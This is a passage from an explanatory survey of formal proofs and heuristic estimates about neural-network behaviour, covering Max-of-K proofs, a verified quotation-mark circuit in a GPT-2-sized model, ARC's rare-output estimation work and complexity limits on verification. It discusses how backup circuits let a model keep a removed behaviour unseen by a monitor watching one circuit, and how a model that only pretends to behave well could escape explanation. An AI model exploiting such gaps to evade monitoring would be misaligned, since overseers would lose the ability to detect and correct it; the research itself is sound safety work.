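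Proof length is therefore most useful as a one-sided test. It is hard to get a short proof with a tight bound from a wrong explanation, because the theorem guarantees the bound whatever the researcher believes. This is useful in a field where plausible explanations have often turned out to be incomplete. Failing to find such a proof is a reason to look for a gap in the explanation, as Wu and colleagues did, but not enough to reject it.

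### What the proof adds to a random test

If the aim is only to establish average accuracy, sampling works better than a proof. Testing one of the four-number networks on 1,000 random sequences takes about 66 million operations, twice as many as the cubic proof. If the network fails on only one of them, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its accuracy is at least 99.5%, well above the cubic proof's 95.3%.

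Unlike a random test, the cubic proof identifies inputs on which the network is safe. It establishes correctness for whole groups of sequences, so an attacker can't make the network fail with any sequence in those groups. Weighting the groups differently also gives a bound for any other distribution of valid inputs. The proof doesn't establish correctness for the remaining 5% of sequences, so it would not rule out a rare failure among them.

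### The five questions

The Max-of-K proofs are about the trained network itself, with all its weights. They use simplified versions of it, but the program bounds the errors of these versions before it produces a result. Each proof guarantees that the network gives the right answer on at least a certain share of inputs. The specification is exact because everyone agrees which of four numbers is largest. The share is calculated over all valid inputs, which is unusual for a guarantee about a neural network and possible here because the task is so small.

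The argument is deductive, but it treats the network's arithmetic as exact. Gross and colleagues describe what a proof about rounding would have to show, but leave that proof to future work. Wu and colleagues do not account for rounding either.

Readers can check the general theorem in the paper and run the published program to reproduce the bound for a particular network. For K = 4, they can also compare the bound with the exact accuracy computed by brute force. For K = 20, that comparison is impossible, so the guarantee depends on the theorem and the program alone.

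## Proving that a GPT-2-sized model closes quotation marks

The Max-of-K transformers have about 8,300 weights. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million, and nobody can describe everything it computes. In the preprint *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, posted in May 2026 and revised in July, Neel Somani attempts a proof about a model of this size. Gross and colleagues did not modify their small networks after training, but Somani picks one behaviour and rebuilds part of the model until a program can check that behaviour.

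Somani is an independent researcher and the preprint's only author. He discloses that an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Pro, helped draft the text, and says the experiments and claims are his own. No independent review or replication appears to have been published by October 2026. His code and the results for each prompt are public, so others could try to replicate his work.

### The task and the four properties

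In Python, quoted text must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* uses this task as an example because a model can solve it simply by remembering the opening mark and repeating it at the end. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a model that works this way. The model was trained with most of its weights set to zero, which keeps its circuits small. An early layer detects quotation marks and their type, and a later attention layer copies the type of the opening mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections and is nearly perfect at the task.

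Somani treats a transformer as a graph of larger components, such as attention outputs and the layers between them. A circuit keeps some of the connections and sets whatever would flow through the others to zero. He states four properties of a circuit on a fixed list of prompts:

- Agreement: on every prompt, the circuit scores the mark chosen by a short reference program above the other mark.
- Invariance: prompts that differ only in irrelevant ways, such as the words inside the quotation, get the same answer.
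- Necessity: for every connection in the circuit, there is at least one prompt on which removing that connection changes the answer.
- Robustness: small changes to the circuit's final internal state never change the answer.

The final internal state is a list of numbers that the output layer converts into a score for each possible next token. Call it r(x) for a prompt x, and let G be the choice between the two marks that follows from it. Robustness of size ε then means

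G(r(x) + η) = G(r(x)) for every x on the list and every η with |ηᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

In other words, someone may raise or lower each number by up to ε, in any combination, without changing the choice. If the output layer is linear, the largest safe ε has a simple formula. Let m(x) be the lead of the right mark over the wrong one, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the weights that the two marks' scores give to the i-th number. The worst change pushes every number in the direction that hurts most and reduces the lead by ε times the sum of |aᵢ − bᵢ|. The answer is therefore safe for every ε below

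ρ(x) = m(x) / Σ|aᵢ − bᵢ|

If the state has two numbers, the weight differences are 3 and −2, and the lead is 0.5, this radius is 0.5/(3 + 2) = 0.1.

### Replacing the parts that resist proof

Somani first tried giving the circuit to an SMT solver, a general-purpose program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints has a solution. Several parts of GPT-2 make this hard. Attention uses exponentials. Normalization layers, which keep the network's numbers at a steady scale, divide by a measure of spread that changes with every input. The units between attention layers compute their outputs using a smooth curve with no straight pieces.

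He trained GPT-2-sized models with substitutes for all three. The units became LeakyReLUs, which multiply negative totals by a small constant where a ReLU would output zero. A normalizer called BandNorm uses only comparisons and thresholds, and sparsemax replaces the exponentials in attention. For attention scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. Sparsemax subtracts 1.25 from each score and sets negative results to zero, which gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

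The substitutes made the model somewhat worse. Its validation loss (average prediction error on held-out text) was 3.134 with the original parts, 3.197 with sparsemax alone, 3.318 with BandNorm alone and 3.330 with all three substitutes.

On a toy transformer with about 8,000 weights, the solver proved all four properties for a quotation circuit with three connections and for a six-connection circuit that chooses between a closing square or curly bracket. Each task had 128 possible inputs. The solver failed at GPT-2 scale. Sparsemax removes the exponentials, but an attention score is still the product of two quantities that depend on the input, and the resulting attention weight is then multiplied by a third.

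BandNorm made verification harder even in small models. It switches between formulas depending on its input, and in one retrained model exactly half the inputs for each task were close to a switching point. Somani found no small change to the internal state that altered the answer for those inputs, but his verifier couldn't prove that none existed. The verifier didn't have this problem with a matching model without normalization.

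### Nearly exact circuits

Before trying to prove anything at GPT-2 scale, Somani had to find a circuit that did the task. He selected circuits on one set of prompts and tested them on a fresh set, which he did not reuse after seeing the results. Two of the bracket circuits were correct on 247 and 255 of 256 fresh prompts.

Because the bracket circuits kept failing on a single prompt, he changed his selection rule before the next test. He now chose the circuit with the largest lead on its worst prompt, and considered size only after that. The next bracket circuit made no mistakes, but it contained all 144 of the model's attention heads (attention units, 12 in each of 12 layers), so it explained very little. The quotation circuit answered 511 of 512 prompts correctly, but his rules required a perfect score, so he stopped there.

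The claim under test covered every prompt of this kind, so 511 out of 512 falls short, though it would be an excellent result for many purposes. The test was also an easy one, because the fresh prompts came from the same generator as the ones used for selection. Even for that generator, one failure in 512 random trials is consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 1%.

Agreement on examples also misled Somani in another experiment. He looked for a short program that describes the behavior of an existing quotation circuit, with a small ReLU network standing in for the circuit. One program agreed with all the examples he had used to choose it, but the solver then found a three-token input, with a double quotation mark in the middle, for which the program chose a double mark and the circuit chose a single one. No other program of the types he allowed matched the circuit either.

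### A circuit built to be proved

Somani then stopped looking for a provable circuit inside the model and constructed one. He did this in three steps.

First, he removed normalization by gradually replacing the changing spread in each normalization layer with a constant over 5,000 further training steps, on about 1.3 billion tokens. The constant can be absorbed into the neighbouring weights, which eliminates the layer. Other researchers had already done this to GPT-2 models with little loss of quality.

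Second, he replaced two attention heads with small programs. Each program uses a fixed rule to select which earlier tokens to attend to, based on their identity and position. For example, the rule might be to attend to the first quotation mark in the prompt. Because the rule does not compare learned quantities, it avoids the products that the solver could not handle.

Third, he retrained the model so that it could use the programs. His small models had shown that this easily goes wrong. A network trained only for the right answers could learn to ignore its program, and if he penalized it for working without the program, the mechanism could move to another head. In the large model he therefore froze every weight except those that determine what the two program heads copy and how they add it to the model's internal state. With those heads switched off, the model is identical before and after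 retraining, so any improvement from retraining must pass through them, and retraining can't have created a new way around them.

The finished quotation circuit has three connections. Fixing the prompt also fixes the programs' selections and lets the verifier work out which side of zero each LeakyReLU's input is on. This shortcut leaves only ordinary arithmetic, which the verifier does with exact fractions. Verification took 66.61 seconds in total, with about 16 seconds to combine the circuit's weights and about 51 to check the 1,280 prompts, or 0.04 seconds per prompt. The circuit satisfied all four properties, and the smallest radius on any prompt was 0.01515. To check the shortcut, Somani also encoded eight prompts in full and got the same results.

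### The backup route

With the two program heads switched off, the model still gave the right answer on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so only 24 answers depended on the mechanism that Somani had installed. For the rest, the model already had another way to close quotation marks. The restriction on retraining guarantees that retraining didn't create this other method, but it doesn't remove the method.

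This is consistent with the proof of necessity, which concerns the circuit on its own, with everything else in the model set to zero. In that setting, each of the three connections is necessary for at least one prompt. In the complete model, other components can perform the same function.

The distinction matters for any safety argument that rests on one circuit. Suppose engineers find a circuit that makes a model reveal passwords, prove exactly what it does and remove it. If the model has a backup route as good as this one, it will still reveal passwords in 98% of the cases, and a monitor that watches only the known circuit would miss them. The same problem affects circuits that people want to keep. A proof that a circuit always raises the score for refusing a dangerous request doesn't show that the model refuses, because other components add to the same output scores and may outweigh it.

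A sound argument must show that the behaviour stops on every input in the domain when the circuit is off. Checking this on a list of prompts takes one extra run per prompt, which is how Somani measured the backup route. If the domain is too large to list, the argument needs a proof about all the components his method leaves out.

Somani was more optimistic about bypasses in his essay *The endgame for mechanistic interpretability*. He wrote that if a bypass exists, a formal search will find a concrete counterexample, and he hoped for proofs that a particular route cannot get around a guard. But he found the bypass in this model by switching off two heads and counting the answers. The verifier could not have found it, because its description of the circuit doesn't include the rest of the model. One behaviour in one model can't show how common bypasses are, but the small models that moved their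 mechanism during retraining suggest that bypasses aren't unique to this network.

### What the proof adds to running the circuit

The proof covers only three connections in a model that Somani had changed so that they could be checked. It does not cover the rest of that model or the original one, and it compares only the scores of the two marks. The 1,280 prompts include those he used to select the circuits and adjust the programs, so he makes no claim about unseen prompts. He also reports a counterexample outside the list, so the result does not hold for quotation marks in general.

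Somani acknowledges that formal verification isn't needed to check that the circuit agrees with the reference program on 1,280 prompts, since one can run the circuit on each and look at the answer. In his view, the solver formulation is valuable because it provides one language for several kinds of claim: that something holds for every prompt, that some prompt exists on which a connection matters, and that an answer stays the same under infinitely many possible changes to the internal state. When a claim is false, the solver returns the input that refutes it.

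This reply is more convincing for the method in general than for the result at GPT-2 scale. On a finite list of prompts, invariance and necessity can also be checked by running the circuit and comparing answers. Only robustness covers infinitely many cases, and without normalization, checking it takes one division per prompt. Somani acknowledges that the verifier did not have to search for anything, and he regards this as the achievement because he had simplified the circuit to make search unnecessary. That is fair, but the experiment is then evidence about how to build provable components, and it provides little evidence about whether solvers can handle the components that training normally produces.

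The robustness radius of 0.01515 applies to changes in internal numbers and gives no protection against a changed prompt, since replacing a single word may change those numbers by much more. The result could still help extend the proof from the circuit to the full model. The difference between the full model's final state and the circuit's is a change η, and if no number in η were larger than 0.01515, the proof would hold for the full model on all 1,280 prompts. That is unlikely here. When Somani removed normalization, the typical spread of the internal values near the output was about 0.3, twenty times the radius, and the circuit leaves out most of what contributes to them. But a model trained so that the rest of its computation barely changes the final state might meet the condition.

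Somani's suggested next steps include installing programs in ordinary pretrained models that use softmax, which may work because the proof never has to describe the frozen part. For behaviours spread across many components, Somani suggests training the model to move the behaviour into a part built for proof.

### Proofs about circuits in unaltered networks

Other researchers work with a smaller network and leave it unmodified. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits in image classifiers that provably match the original network on every image within a small distance of given ones. They feed the circuit and the full network the same input and use the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove that their scores never differ by more than a set tolerance. Starting from the full network, they remove one component at a time and keep each removal only if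 the proof still succeeds.

For comparison, they ran the same procedure but replaced the proof with a check on sampled images. The table gives averages over 100 circuits of each kind. Size is the number of units for the digits and the number of image filters for the rest.

| Images | Sampled circuits that match on the whole region | Size, sampled | Size, proved | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
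| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled circuits took less than a second each, and most of them stopped matching the network on some input very close to the images that had produced them. Slightly larger circuits fixed this. These results agree with Somani's failures on fresh prompts, and they are stronger evidence because they cover four datasets and hundreds of circuits. The proofs also show that the circuit behaves like the network it came from, which Somani's proofs do not.

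Hadad and colleagues also question setting the rest of the network to zero, as Somani does, because the removed components may never be zero in normal use. In a second experiment, they let these components take any values they could reach on a region of inputs. Only 38% to 58% of the circuits found with zeros still matched the network. Their alternative procedure proves the match for all these values, but takes up to 90 minutes per circuit.

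Their paper also helps clarify what a proof of necessity establishes. For example, a circuit could have three components that output x₂, x₁ and x₁, where each x is 0 or 1, and combine them by XOR, which is 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the result is x₂. Removing any single component breaks the circuit, so each one is necessary in Somani's sense. But removing both copies of x₁ leaves a one-component circuit that still outputs x₂. Somani states that his necessity property doesn't guarantee the smallest possible circuit. Hadad and colleagues define stricter versions and show under what conditions a search is certain to find circuits that meet them, although the strictest can take far more computation.

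The circuit one finds may also depend on the examples used to find it. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that rephrasing the prompts can change a circuit markedly. To address this, it adapts randomized smoothing to sets of examples. The method repeatedly deletes most of the examples at random, runs any existing circuit-finding method on the rest, and counts how often each component appears in the resulting circuits.

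Suppose each example has a 90% chance of deletion, and a component appears in more than 95% of the runs. Now someone replaces five examples. In 0.9⁵ = 59% of the runs, all five are deleted anyway, so the replacement makes no difference. Even if it changes the outcome in all the other 41%, the component still appears in more than 54% of the runs, which is a majority. In general, if p is the probability of deletion and τ the required share of runs, a decision to include or exclude a component is safe against r changes as long as

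pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

The method leaves a component undecided when the vote on it isn't clear enough. The guarantee is statistical because the vote shares come from a limited number of runs. Anani and colleagues applied the method to an unaltered GPT-2 small, on tasks such as working out which of two people in a sentence received something. The resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than those of the underlying method and were at least as accurate. But the certificate applies to the search for a circuit, so a search that returned the same misleading circuit every time could still be certified.

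### The five questions

Somani's proof covers a three-connection circuit inside a GPT-2-sized model that has no normalization and has two attention heads replaced by programs. For the 1,280 listed prompts, it establishes agreement, invariance, necessity, and robustness within a radius of 0.01515.

The argument is deductive and uses exact fractions, but it does not cover rounding in the running model.

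So far only Somani has checked the result, with software he wrote himself. It would be easier to recheck than most guarantees about neural networks because the proof involves no search. Another programmer could recompute all 1,280 cases from the published weights with any software that handles fractions exactly.

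## Heuristic explanations in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supported the compact proofs about Max-of-K networks, but concluded from them that provable guarantees for large neural networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. It is trying to replace proofs with heuristic explanations, which are less demanding. A proof must rule out every interaction between parts of a network that could invalidate the result, including interactions nobody has reason to expect, while a heuristic explanation may assume there are none until someone points one out.

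### Worst cases and typical cases

Suppose a calculation about a network leaves n small errors, each either 0.01 or −0.01. A proof that can't determine the signs must allow for the worst case, where the errors add up to 0.01n. If the signs are independent and both are equally likely, the products of different errors average zero. The square of the sum then averages 0.0001n, so the typical size of the sum is 0.01√n.

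| Number of errors | Worst case | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10 |

If the network's answer can tolerate a total error of just under 20, the proof fails at 2,000 errors, while the heuristic argument still works at a million.

A proof could use the smaller figure if it showed that the errors have no pattern, but it is hard to prove anything about structureless noise. ARC points out that mathematicians have the same problem with π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of its digits are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives that answer. ARC wants to allow this kind of reasoning.

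A heuristic conclusion, however, remains open to revision. Suppose someone discovers that 1,000 of the 10,000 errors always have the same sign because they come from the same unit. Together these add 10 or −10, so the typical total rises from 1 to about 10. The new estimate is still far below the worst case of 100, but the old one was too low by a factor of about ten. The reliability of a heuristic explanation therefore depends on how thoroughly people have searched for such patterns.

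Gabriel Wu tried this approach on a Max-of-K network while visiting ARC. His explanation roughly follows the cubic proof by Gross and colleagues, but estimates the errors instead of bounding them. The resulting estimate is much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved bounds.

### Surprise accounting

In 2024, Jacob Hilton of ARC proposed surprise accounting, a way to measure how much a heuristic explanation explains. It adds the surprise in the explanation itself to the surprise that remains in the behaviour once one knows the explanation. Both are measured in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so correctly predicting a coin toss carries one bit.

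Hilton's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed two halves, each with seven AND or OR gates and some NOT gates, and a final OR gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left in the behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
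| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 TRUE outputs carries 1 bit of surprise, the same as a fair coin toss. The final gate is an OR gate, which gives TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so knowing about it reduces the surprise to log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits per output. Including the pattern of NOT gates, which involves 15 pairs of connections, adds 15 bits to the explanation. The pattern makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the probability of TRUE to 0.78125 and reduces the total surprise by about 15 bits.

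The last pattern adds seven bits and removes all the remaining surprise. "A and B" is false exactly when "not A or not B" is true. Together, the patterns imply that one half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other, so one half is always TRUE.

An explanation of this kind can also show what happens on untested inputs. If Hilton had tested only 200 inputs, the 23-bit explanation would still have had the lowest total in the table, and it would have covered the other 56.

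In this case the best explanation is also a proof, but it doesn't have to be. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that the best available explanation may be that its output looks random.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

ARC wants to use such explanations to estimate how often a model would do something very harmful. Plain sampling can't do this for rare failures, because n trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3/n. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares four alternatives to plain sampling for estimating how often a model gives a particular token the highest score. It tests them on transformers with one, two and four layers, using eight types of random input, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words, with each token drawn independently.

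They first ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each type to measure the true probabilities. They then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so with plain sampling the chosen token would usually not appear at all.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for the bias. Suppose a program fails only on the six-digit code 777777, which has a probability of one in a million. If a tester makes each digit a 7 with probability 0.7, about 12% of the codes trigger the failure. Counting each failure as 0.0000085 instead of 1 then gives the correct failure rate on average. Wu and Hilton's simpler version chooses the token at each position separately, according to how much it tends to raise the target's score. The other version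 changes one token at a time in a random walk, which lets it find combinations of tokens that raise the score together.

The other two methods extrapolate from values inside the model. Quadratic logit decomposition splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and assumes they are independent. Suppose the target token appears only when both parts raise its score, and each does so in one run out of 1,000. The 65,536 runs would probably not include one where both do. But combining every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion artificial states, and about one in a million of them produces the token. The last method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

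Both versions of importance sampling did better than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve barely improved on using the same constant estimate for every token. The simpler importance sampler did better on smaller models, and the random walk did better on larger ones. Wu and Hilton attribute this difference to interactions between tokens.

The methods closest to ARC's idea therefore performed worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in them because importance sampling works only if it can find an input that triggers the output. For a model that computes the hash function SHA-256, finding an input for a given output is infeasible, but treating the output as random immediately gives a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶. Developers could also train a model to lower its estimated failure rate. With importance sampling, this amounts to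 the familiar practice of training on known failures. Training against an estimate based on the model's internal values might also reduce failures nobody has found.

The ranking also depends on how one scores mistakes. Wu and Hilton's penalty for estimating a true probability p as q is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Because the methods often returned zero, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would know those probabilities in practice.

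They repeated the comparison with a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero and so needs no such adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate. They also tested their own method, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, nine steps with a probability of one in ten each give one in a billion. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat quadratic logit decomposition on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When the score penalized underestimates much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. That bias may be acceptable in a safety check, where a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed danger.

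All these experiments concern a single token after random text. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer could filter out a dangerous token, and that the behaviours people worry about involve long outputs or actions in the world.

### Trying to match random sampling

In 2025, ARC adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as random sampling can with about the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that an algorithm can do this. Sampling 1/ε² inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output, so the algorithm's expected squared error must be no larger. Besides the network's weights, the algorithm receives an explanation, which can be up to about as long as the weights and doesn't have to be understandable to people.

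The algorithm has to work from the network's structure and may not assume that the inputs it has tested are representative. Suppose its estimate of the average output is 0, and the network then outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Random sampling would give an estimate of 1. ARC's algorithm would change its estimate only for those 100 inputs, unless the explanation gave a reason why the others should behave the same way.

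The first version of the conjecture had a loophole, since the explanation could simply state the average. ARC therefore requires a single explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

ARC expects an algorithm that matches sampling in every case to far outperform it on networks with a lot of structure. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples in total, and multiplying them gives 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the catastrophe's probability by direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

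ARC has so far matched sampling mainly on problems with random components. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods for several such problems, including estimating how many assignments satisfy a random logical formula. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports results for neural networks with random weights.

One can calculate how averages pass through a layer without running the network. If a ReLU's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. Multiplying such averages by the next layer's weights and adding the results gives the average inputs to that layer's ReLUs. ARC's method also tracks how values vary together and how their distribution differs from a bell curve.

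On networks with four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs, the best versions of this method beat sampling over a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets. In some cases they matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. They were also better at estimating the probabilities of rare events. With about as much computation as N samples take, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with a relative error below 30%.

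These are good results, but ARC measures computation by counting operations, and on real hardware its unoptimized program often takes longer than sampling. More importantly, the networks are untrained, and patterns that the method ignores may matter much more in a trained network. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step, updating an explanation throughout training, to be much harder. It has also opened a contest for better estimates on random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

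### Trained networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) asks what it would mean to understand a frontier model completely, and starts with models that have only dozens to hundreds of parameters. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of such models. ARC has focused most on the ones that read a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

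| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | ARC's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Full explanation |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling, probably a full explanation |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No adequate estimate |

With two numbers, x₁ and x₂, the second largest is the smaller one. A network built by hand can solve this perfectly by comparing ReLU(x₂ − x₁) with ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The trained network does something similar: its answer depends on whether a₁x₁ − a₂x₂ is positive or negative, where a₁ and a₂ are positive numbers that take different values in six regions of inputs. In four regions, knowing which of the two is larger is enough to show that the answer is right. In the other two regions, a₁ and a₂ are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network fails only when x₁ and x₂ are almost equal. ARC calculates an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very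 close to the measured rate.

This explanation contains about 40 bits of surprise: 14 for the signs and sizes of the parameters, 4 for the comparisons in four regions, and 22 for the near-equality in the other two. ARC counts an explanation as complete if its total surprise does not exceed the bits of optimization used to select the network. It thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

The 432-parameter network has too many regions to check one by one. ARC found that 5 of the network's 16 hidden units approximately track running maximums, some of which leave out one number. It used this idea to design a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. However, most of the trained network's other units have denser connections, and ARC hasn't worked out how errors in its approximate description build up. ARC would see an estimate that matches sampling on this network as a major research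 breakthrough.

GPT-2 small has nearly 300,000 times as many parameters. The Max-of-K networks are also larger, and Gross and colleagues proved bounds on their accuracy. But those bounds would not meet ARC's standard, because random tests with the same amount of computation usually come closer to the true accuracy.

ARC argues that fully understanding models with billions of parameters probably requires getting to where models with a few hundred are easy to understand. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by FAR.AI, ARC's team turned to simpler, randomly initialized networks after its experiments with small transformers. Failure is easy to recognize in these tests because the estimates can be checked against sampling.

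### When the assumption is wrong

The main objection to heuristic estimates is that they can be badly wrong without any warning. If the same phrase triggers all three conditions in the earlier example, the true probability of catastrophe may be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate, yet every step in the calculation would look the same as before.

Parulekar and Liu's method relies on a simplified distribution of the model's internal values. Some of its estimates for hexadecimal inputs were far too low because extreme values didn't follow that distribution. Parulekar and Liu could see these errors only because they had the true probabilities from Wu and Hilton's billions of samples.

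An adversary could also choose weights that violate the assumption, as Zombori and colleagues did with rounding errors.

The closest thing to a reply in ARC's work is a proposal to build the explanation during training. A second algorithm would monitor training and record what training selects for, using roughly no more compute than training itself. Suppose someone tries many random settings of the weights and keeps the one with the most unusual average output. A person who sees only the final weights may have no short way to explain that average, but a record of the search would show that the weights were selected for it.

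The estimator would have to accept this explanation without checking it. Checking it could multiply the estimator's running time by the number of parameters (about 124 million for GPT-2 small), which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible. ARC's broader plan still calls for an estimator that is robust to adversaries.

This reply is reasonable for a developer who controls training from start to finish, but much less useful to someone who downloads a finished model or to a regulator who doesn't trust the developer's explanation. The accuracy ARC hopes for is also an average over random training runs, so there could still be a serious error in one of them. The reply is mostly a plan so far, since ARC has no such algorithm for a fully trained network of realistic size.

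### A former researcher's doubts

David Matolcsi worked on theory at ARC for a little more than a year and became sceptical of its agenda. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi (2025) writes that his biggest worry about finding explanations concerns facts that a model learns from its data. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the model can explain why the man had that name. An explanation has to take this as given. But if it may also take as given that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, it will fail to expose a model that only pretends to be well behaved. Matolcsi didn't see how ARC would tell these two kinds of assumption apart.

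Matolcsi also doubts that ARC can create a formal language for heuristic arguments, which mathematicians have long used without one. Elsewhere, he recalls that he couldn't answer when outsiders asked what it means for an argument to explain a behaviour, or what kind of object such an argument is. He says people at ARC usually gave their full plan a 10% to 20% chance of success, and his own estimate is much lower.

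ARC has since clarified its position. It now treats only facts about outside data as given, and expects to explain everything a network computes from them. For example, it should be possible to predict from a chess program's structure how much losing its queen reduces its chance of beating a particular opponent. ARC also wants the facts it takes as given to be as simple as possible, such as "Obama" following "Barack", rather than "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

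This answers part of Matolcsi's objection. The conjecture about sampling also partly answers the outsiders' question, since an explanation is now whatever information lets the estimator do as well as sampling. But explaining everything a network computes is more ambitious than the goal Matolcsi criticized, and ARC hasn't yet done it for a network with 432 parameters.

### The five questions

Wu and Hilton's estimates are for unaltered, trained transformers with up to four layers. ARC's results on wide networks apply to networks with random weights, and its explanations in AlgZoo cover very small trained networks.

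The estimated property is a number, such as the probability of a particular token or the average accuracy. The inputs come from an exactly defined distribution, either independent tokens or numbers drawn from a normal distribution, so none of these estimates covers text that a user or attacker chooses.

Quadratic logit decomposition is heuristic because it assumes independence, while importance sampling is statistical. ARC's method for wide networks has a mathematical guarantee about its average error over random weights, but not about its error for any particular network. The explanation of the 10-parameter network is close to a deductive argument.

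Researchers check these estimates by running the model on a much larger number of samples. Wu and Hilton showed that this works for a probability of one in a billion, but nobody could run a model often enough to check an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸.

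## Theorems on what cannot be verified

ARC's doubts about proofs come from its attempts to write them, so a better method could still show that ARC is wrong. Other researchers have proved limits that apply to every method. Some of these researchers conclude that nobody will ever be able to certify an advanced AI system as aligned, but most of the theorems don't support a claim that strong.

### Why checking a ReLU network is NP-complete

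Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a linear property is NP-complete. If an algorithm could always do this in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size), thousands of other hard problems would have polynomial-time algorithms too. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

The proof shows that a network can encode 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula like this one true:

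(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not b or c or d)

If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a network can compute "not a" as 1 − a, and "a or b or c" as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c). It then adds the values of the three brackets. The total is 3 exactly when all three are true, for instance when b and c are 1 and a and d are 0. Any method that can decide whether the network ever outputs 3 can therefore decide whether the formula can be satisfied.

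A network also accepts fractions, so the encoding has to exclude them. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that the part Katz and colleagues had designed for this lets some fractions through, including one half. If every input is one half, each bracket adds up to 1.5 and counts as true, so the network reaches the highest total even for a formula that nobody can satisfy. Sälzer and Lange repair the proof by giving the network an extra output for each input x:

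ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

This is zero only if x is 0 or 1, so the property can require all the extra outputs to be zero. Katz and colleagues had fixed the same error differently in a later version.

Sälzer and Lange also closed a gap in the other half of the proof, which shows that the problem is in NP. A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short justification that is quick to check. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the justification, but hadn't shown that one can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are active. Given this list, the remaining problem is linear, so standard algorithms can solve it in polynomial time. It follows that if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, verification takes polynomial time however many linear units the network has.

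The problem is still NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights take only three values: one negative, one positive and zero.

All these results concern the worst case. An algorithm that must work for every network has to handle even ones built to encode a difficult formula. Trained networks may be much easier to verify, as the ACAS Xu networks now are for the best verifiers. The theorem doesn't predict which other networks will be this easy.

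### Rice's theorem

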